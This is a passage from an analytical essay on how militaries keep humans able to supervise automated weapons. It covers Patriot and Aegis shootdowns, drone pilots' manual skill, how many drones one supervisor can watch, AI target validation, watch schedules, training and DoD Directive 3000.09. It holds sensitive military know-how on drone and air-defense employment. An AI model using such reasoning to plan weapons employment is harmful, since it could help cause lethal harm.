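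An army could test the prediction by randomly assigning recruits to two courses of equal length, one with guidance from the first day and one that begins with manual attacks. Both groups would then fly simulated attacks in which the lock sometimes failed while the video continued. Instructors would measure how quickly each pilot noticed the failure, how long they took to steer back toward the target, and whether the drone hit it. They should repeat the test after some months of assisted flying, since the group that began with manual attacks may lose any advantage it had.

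If one group hit the target on 20% of these attacks and the other on 10%, the test would need about 200 attacks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each pilot flew several attacks, because results from the same pilot tend to be similar. That is still a small number for a country that used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

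Combat records could provide a quicker but weaker answer. A brigade could compare pilots who learned to fly before final guidance was common with those who learned later, using only flights on which the lock failed and the link held. But the earlier pilots would have more experience, and those still flying in 2026 might be unusually good or careful. Commanders might also give them the hardest targets.

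### When lost skill may be worth it

Even if the prediction is right, an army short of pilots might accept the loss. Suppose drones hit their targets 80% of the time when guidance works, whoever is flying. Suppose also that without guidance, a pilot with full manual training hits 20% of the time and a pilot from a course half as long hits 10%. The 80% and 20% figures are the brigade's, and the 10% is invented.

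| Flights on which guidance works | Hits per 100 attacks, full course | Hits per 100 attacks, short course |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74 | 73 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 |
| None | 20 | 10 |

When guidance is reliable, the extra training adds one hit per hundred attacks. If the short course also lets the army train twice as many pilots, they will make at least as many hits in total even when guidance never works. They will use twice as many drones, but another hundred at $400 each cost $40,000. Heavy losses strengthen the case for the short course, because an army benefits less from longer training if it loses pilots soon afterward.

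The same losses also show the main weakness of this argument, which is that doubling the number of pilots near the front gives the enemy twice as many people to target. An army that cares about its pilots would rather use guidance to get the same number of hits with fewer of them.

Guidance might also fail on many drones at once. If Russia found a camouflage or decoy that defeated one widely used module, the army could go from the first row of the table to the last within days. It would then need manual skill in every brigade but could not teach it that quickly. The average hit rate before the failure would not reflect this risk, since the two groups would have been almost equal. An army could guard against it by using several kinds of guidance or by keeping some pilots who can attack by hand.

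The argument also requires that only a drone is lost when an attack fails. That is often the case when a drone misses an empty truck, but more is lost when an interceptor misses an attack drone heading for an apartment building, or when a drone locks on to a friendly vehicle. A short course could reasonably leave out some steering practice, but cutting practice in telling targets apart would be much harder to justify, because final guidance does not do that for the pilot.

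### One supervisor, many drones

Supervising several drones raises the same problems as keeping watch when little happens. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half of the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task over the session.

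Distraction did not always hurt their performance. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He checked the display periodically, often enough to assist the automation when needed. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. This works when problems can wait for the next check, but it would be a poor strategy for a Patriot operator who has 30 seconds to decide.

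Giving people more to do may not solve the problem either. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* found that people in a similar simulation kept themselves busier than the task required. The busier ones were better at searching for and destroying targets, but their interventions hindered the automation's tracking.

A simple calculation shows when there are too many drones for an informed takeover. Suppose that a supervisor looks at each drone in turn for d seconds, long enough to understand what it is doing, and needs another t seconds to decide and act. A mistake that begins just after one look goes unnoticed until the end of the next, a full round later. If a mistake becomes irreversible after w seconds, the largest number of drones the supervisor can be sure of catching in time is:

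n = (w − t) / d

If a supervisor needs 10 seconds to look at each drone, roughly the time people need to recover from an interruption, and 10 seconds to decide and act, they can manage five drones when they have a minute to correct a mistake and two when they have 30 seconds. With ten drones, a round of looks takes 100 seconds, so a supervisor with a minute to act would catch only about half of the mistakes in time. An FPV drone's final run lasts 14 to 18 seconds, which is too short for one supervisor to reliably cover even two drones, so informed takeover requires one person per drone or a decision made before lock-on.

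Those limits assume that the supervisor is never distracted. If the supervisor were distracted half of the time, as Cummings and colleagues' participants nearly were, each round would take about twice as long and the limit of five would fall to two. Alerts can raise the limit considerably, because the supervisor learns of a lost lock before reaching that drone in the round. But a drone that locks on to the wrong vehicle triggers no alert, so alerts don't raise the limit for that mistake.

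The Cipher Brief warns of a similar overload before the attack. It reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and that people still validate the targets. It asks when this validation becomes a fiction. One person working without a break would have 50 seconds per target, but ten people working 40-hour weeks could spend two minutes on each. The volume alone therefore doesn't make the checks meaningless, though people have less time for them than the weekly average suggests when targets move or arrive in bursts.

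The article proposes treating approval rates near 100% under a heavy load as a warning sign. That is sensible, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the computer were nearly always right. An army could distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve without checking by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they reject.

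## Training, crew rotation and practice in manual control

Planting known errors in a queue can expose a reviewer who approves everything, but it doesn't by itself improve the reviewer's work. Commanders can improve it by changing what they teach, how long each person stays at the console and in the job, and how often crews do the computer's work by hand. These remedies can work against one another. Short watches, for example, help operators stay attentive but leave the crew knowing less about the situation.

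### Drills and hard cases

In a rote drill, a hostile symbol appears and the crew runs the firing sequence. Hawley and colleagues consider drills suitable for moving and setting up a battery, where the right steps are always the same. In an air battle, the crew must also decide whether to fire, which drills leave out. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators trained this way become as brittle as the computer, able to handle standard cases but not unusual ones.

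The alternative is practice on what he calls "tough cases". In one such case, the lieutenant in the imagined battery might see a hostile symbol on a cruise missile's course while the flight schedule is one jet short. In one run the track is the jet, and in the next it is a missile that happens to arrive at the same time. Instructors need both versions because a crew that met only misclassified jets would learn another rote response, holding fire whenever something looked odd.

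Hawley and colleagues recommend "deliberate practice", in which people refine their skills over a long period under a teacher or coach. In air defense, they argue, this takes valid scenarios, an effective review after each exercise and enough time. The review is especially important for crews who seldom fire, because they get little feedback on the job. Laboratory research gives some support for this use of feedback. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes studies in which telling people about their hits and false alarms improved their detection of signals. The improvement lasted into a later session without feedback and carried over to similar tasks. However, the participants were not weapons crews, and a misclassified jet is harder to define than a laboratory signal.

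The evidence that hard cases produce better air defense crews is weaker. Hawley and colleagues rely on research from fields they consider similar, citing a study of chess for the importance of practice and a chapter on sport for what training should contain. Chess players and athletes get clear results and can make thousands of attempts. Missile crews rarely face hard cases on duty, but training could bring them closer to this because the decision in a hard case takes only about a minute. At three minutes for each scenario and its review, an hour a week would give a crew about 1,000 attempts a year. The main difficulty would be writing enough different scenarios. If instructors reuse a small set, crews will learn the answers and the hard cases will become routine drills.

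No set of scenarios can include a failure that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore advised trainers to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She warned that practice in recognizing known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. But trainers can simulate faults that trainees don't know about, and trainees can practice solving problems with the information they have. A useful strategy for the lieutenant might be to ask what information about a track the computer lacks and who would have it. Asking this could reveal a broken transponder, a false track caused by interference or an enemy decoy. It won't help if nobody has the missing information or there is no time to ask.

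### Hawley's requirements and the official rules

Hawley sets three conditions for developing and using highly automated weapons prudently. Users must accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. Crews must have a high level of expertise, built on hands-on work with tough cases. Finally, the military must change how it develops weapons. The Pentagon's usual process, which Hawley calls an "irreversible waterfall", fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

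A reliable computer makes few mistakes for crews to learn from, so without the training Hawley wants, they can hardly learn when to trust it. Training can't make up for every design fault, however. If operators have few ways to influence an engagement, a better-trained crew may recognize a mistake sooner but still be unable to do much about it.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and procedures. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy action. This requirement is close to Hawley's point about fallibility. But the directive sets no minimum hours, no limit on the time since an operator last practiced,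 and no standard for working without the automation, though the services can set their own.

Senior officials must also check the training for some autonomous weapons before the military fields them. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, which seems to describe Patriot's automatic mode. A new weapon like Patriot, the system involved in the 2003 shootdowns, might therefore not need this outside check, although its service would still have to certify the operators.

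These rules may change. The White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days, and the update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A Senate committee finished its own proposal in June as part of a draft defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safes that enable manual control, and a repository of failures and near misses.

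The Arms Control Association's summary mentions no requirement that operators practice manual control. Without practice, a fail-safe could transfer control to an operator who can't use the weapon manually. The repository of near misses might do more for training, since each one is a hard case with a known answer. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

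The services' training reforms are hard to judge from outside. In 2017, Hawley thought the Army still had "a long way to go" on training times, methods and standards, despite its changes to Patriot training since 2003. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy started 15 training initiatives led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. TWZ doesn't describe their content, so they could involve hard cases, more drills or something else.

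The Gettysburg lacked joint training with its strike group, and automation can also weaken teamwork. Hawley and colleagues point out that automation reduces how often crew members need to deal with one another, so they may coordinate poorly when they suddenly have to. Training whole crews together with the headquarters and aircraft they depend on would address this, but it costs more than training one operator at a console.

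### Watch schedules

An operator's detection rate can fall within the first half hour of a watch, so the obvious remedy for inattention is to keep watches short. If three operators take turns at one console for 12 hours in half-hour spells, each watches for four hours in total and has an hour off between spells.

However, an operator who has just sat down knows little about what has been happening. Bainbridge's plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. If each missile operator arrives 15 minutes before taking over, the time each spends at the console rises from four hours to six. Because every handover costs the same 15 minutes, longer watches need less extra time:

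| Length of watch | Handovers in 12 hours | Time at the console per operator | Longest unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12 | 5 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3 | 4 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 15 minutes |

With the overlap, even the shortest schedule keeps people at the screen for more than half an hour at a time. This may not matter much, because two people are at the console for half of the shift, and in the Fort Bliss experiments, pairs who could tell each other about signals kept detecting them well. If operators came in 30 minutes early, as some of the operators Bainbridge described did, there would always be two people at the console, and each of the three would spend eight hours there.

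Frequent handovers also give a crew more chances to lose information. Suppose four jets fly out and one is still missing two hours later. If each handover has a 95% chance of passing on the count, the operator on duty will know about the missing jet 81% of the time with half-hour watches (four handovers) and 95% of the time with two-hour watches (one handover). The 95% figure is invented, but if handovers can lose the count at all, the operator is more likely to know it with longer watches.

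A written count of the jets would reduce that loss. A handover checklist could also cover the weapon's mode, the state of the launchers and any faulty equipment, such as the Gettysburg's IFF, which the new watch did not know was failing. But a checklist would miss anything nobody thought to include, such as an operator's impression that one track has been behaving strangely.

Short breaks may be a better compromise. At Fort Bliss, ten minutes' rest after each half hour kept detection almost constant through a 90-minute test. One operator could therefore run the console for four hours, with a colleague covering only the breaks. The main operator would miss ten minutes at a time and could catch up quickly. Over a 12-hour shift, each of the three operators would watch for four hours, three as the main operator and one covering for someone else. This is the same total as in the schedule without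 overlaps.

This arrangement would put someone who knows less about the situation on watch for a quarter of the time. Keeping the main operator within earshot would help, though it would make the break less restful. The Fort Bliss test was much too short to show whether ten-minute breaks still work in the fourth hour.

Commanders who are short of people might be tempted to use stimulants or electrical brain stimulation as substitutes for rest. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe a study in which ten pilots who took the stimulant modafinil rated themselves more alert during 37 hours without sleep. In another study, a weak electric current through the scalp improved target detection in a simulated air traffic control task, but a different study of such currents found worse performance. The pilots who took modafinil badly needed sleep, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the drug would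 affect a rested operator watching a dull screen.

No schedule works without enough people, which may be why the understaffed Predator squadron was no less tired after moving its pilots to monthly shift changes. Half-hour watches would probably also fail if operators spent the time between them on maintenance and radio duty.

### Leaving the job before mastering it

Career rotation, which moves people between jobs over years, affects expertise rather than attention. Hawley complains that it took Patriot operators off the console before they became proficient. He adds that training before the 2003 war had focused too much on certifying crews for the duty roster and too little on developing their skill.

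The length of a posting strongly affects how many experts a unit has. If operators arrive at a steady rate and need 18 months to become expert, a quarter of them are experts at any time when postings last two years, and 62.5% are when postings last four. The 18 months is a guess, but for any learning period shorter than the original posting, doubling the posting more than doubles the time each operator serves as an expert.

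Some evidence from Patriot crews suggests that experience helps. In the 1992 study by Orvis and colleagues, more experienced operators did better in simulated air battles. But the study compared different soldiers, and good operators may be more likely to stay in the job. Hawley and colleagues also warn that experience does not automatically produce skill. Two more years of uneventful duty might add little without hard cases and feedback.

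Longer postings also have drawbacks. Soldiers may need a variety of jobs to earn promotion, and some may leave the Army if it keeps them in such a dull job for years. Hawley compares Patriot units unfavorably with "high-reliability organizations", such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control facilities and aircraft carrier flight decks, which stay wary of small errors that could grow into disasters. He notes that several of these had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organizations. To get expert Patriot crews, the Army might similarly have to let them build careers under different rules from other soldiers.

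The Army plans to merge air and missile defense roles into one specialty from October 2026. This might let soldiers change posts without leaving air defense. But it could also spread their practice over more kinds of equipment, and an operator who changes systems every two years would still be a beginner for much of their career.

### Practicing by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was "laughable", she wrote, they would need simulators. Switching to semi-automatic mode gives a missile crew little practice on a quiet night, but the crew can still practice identification. With Patriot's identification switch on manual, the crew could identify each passing aircraft itself, then check its answers against the flight schedule or with headquarters. The crew would work with real tracks and get prompt feedback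 without firing a missile.

Practicing on a loaded weapon is dangerous. In the Hornet shootdown, the battery fired after an order that the tactical director meant only as preparation. Every practice procedure adds orders that someone can misunderstand. A control such as Weapon Safe, which blocks any launch without explicit consent, reduces this risk. An attack could also begin during practice, while the crew is still sorting tracks that the computer would already have sorted. Manual identification therefore makes most sense when the threat is low and the crew can switch back to automatic identification at once.

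Simulators avoid the danger, and they don't all have to be expensive. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behavior of a process. Pictures are enough for faults that people can recognize from a steady display, but faults that show up as changes over time need a moving simulation, and fast, accurate reactions need a highly realistic one. A jet's movement may reveal that it has been misclassified, so still pictures of a screen would not be enough. Crews could practice judging tracks on ordinary computers and save the real console for key sequences. That would also leave more time for watching the sky, because a Patriot battery has only one control station and a crew can't watch properly while using it for a simulated battle.

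Simulated practice may not match a real failure, even a known one. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait, for example, could not reproduce the known problem of false tracks. Hawley worries more generally that routine training does not always develop the skills people need in extreme situations, which are when someone has to intervene.

Another method is to insert test tracks into the live picture. Bainbridge described artificially raising the signal rate as a common suggestion for keeping people attentive. On a Patriot screen, the test would be a friendly aircraft with a hostile symbol, and the correct response would be to question the symbol.

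Such tests may affect operators' willingness to speak up more than their ability to tell a jet from a missile. In the earlier signal detection example, a lieutenant who questioned only about ten correct classifications in 10,000 caught about four errors out of ten. If frequent tests made the same lieutenant readier to object, the lieutenant might catch seven errors but would also question about 90 correct classifications. The extra questions would be worthwhile on a quiet night, when each takes one radio call, but not in a barrage. Feedback after each test might also improve the lieutenant's judgment, which would help in both situations.

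Bainbridge called it a mistake to increase the rate of computer failure artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. With one staged error a week and one real error a year, a crew would see 53 errors a year, though the computer had made only one. Instructors can correct that impression by revealing each test soon afterward, but they can't stop the crew from wondering whether a real missile is another test.

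Too little trust in automation can be as harmful as too much. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Test tracks on a loaded battery carry a worse risk, because by Hawley's later account a false track led a Patriot to hit the Hornet. Software could mark test tracks so that the battery can't fire at them, but the crew's safety check would then depend on one more piece of software working correctly. It would be safer to run the tests while the launchers physically can't fire and another battery is covering the area.

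Exercises with aids switched off train a different skill, managing with less information. A ship's crew might work for an hour without IFF or its data link, and have to identify returning jets from their flight plans, radar emissions and voice calls. If instructors announce the failure, the crew practices coping with it but not noticing it. The Gettysburg's watch had trouble noticing failures, so some should come unannounced. These exercises are expensive because they need real aircraft, other units and time at sea, and the ship must not be able to fire at its partners. Too many unannounced failures could also reduce trust again.

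New operators could also learn manual operation before they use the automation. Hawley and colleagues pass on this advice from two aviation researchers, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who wanted people to have some basis for judging the computer's work. This is the most direct answer to the generation problem. It makes the course longer, since trainees have to learn two ways of doing the job, and the manual skill will fade if they never use it again.

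### Whether expert crews can supervise reliably

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on working weapons crews. The Predator squadron changed its shift schedule, but the trial had no comparison group and took place during a staff shortage. Orvis and colleagues studied Patriot operators but did not assign anyone to more experience or training. The Fort Bliss experiments assigned people to breaks, partners and supervision, but the participants were new trainees watching lamps. Support for hard scenarios, manual identification, test tracks and exercises without aids comes from theory, other occupations and the judgment of people such as Hawley. Armies may have better evidence that they have not published.

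Hawley has become more pessimistic. In 2005, he and his colleagues proposed raising operators' skill as a practical way to reduce the problems of supervision. They cited research showing that highly skilled people maintain situation awareness with less effort and recover it faster after an interruption. By 2017, he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and was no longer sure what adequate training for it would be.

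His pessimism deserves weight because of his long experience with Patriot. But the crews he observed had never received the training he recommended, so their failures do not show what it could achieve. The evidence for the optimistic view is also limited, because experts in chess and sport make decisions frequently, while an air defense supervisor may wait months for one that matters. The 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues were experts by any ordinary standard, and many still made serious errors on tasks they no longer practiced.

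The two views are easier to reconcile when parts of the job are considered separately. Expertise probably does little to keep an operator alert at a screen where nothing happens, and breaks or a partner help more. Expertise should help much more once the operator suspects a mistake. The Patriot crews that held fire after the Hornet's loss had no reported special training, but they had a reason to be suspicious and looked more closely.

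Expertise could also save time, though perhaps not as much as better information. The earlier estimate of 30 to 40 seconds for an informed veto included 7 to 15 seconds to regain situation awareness and 15 seconds to ask headquarters a question. If expertise halved the time to regain awareness, it would save about 4 to 8 seconds. A data link that already showed the answer on screen could save most of the 15 seconds spent asking headquarters. With both, an informed veto would take roughly 13 to 17 seconds, still too long for the supersonic missile's 11-second window but well within a Patriot crew's 30 seconds.
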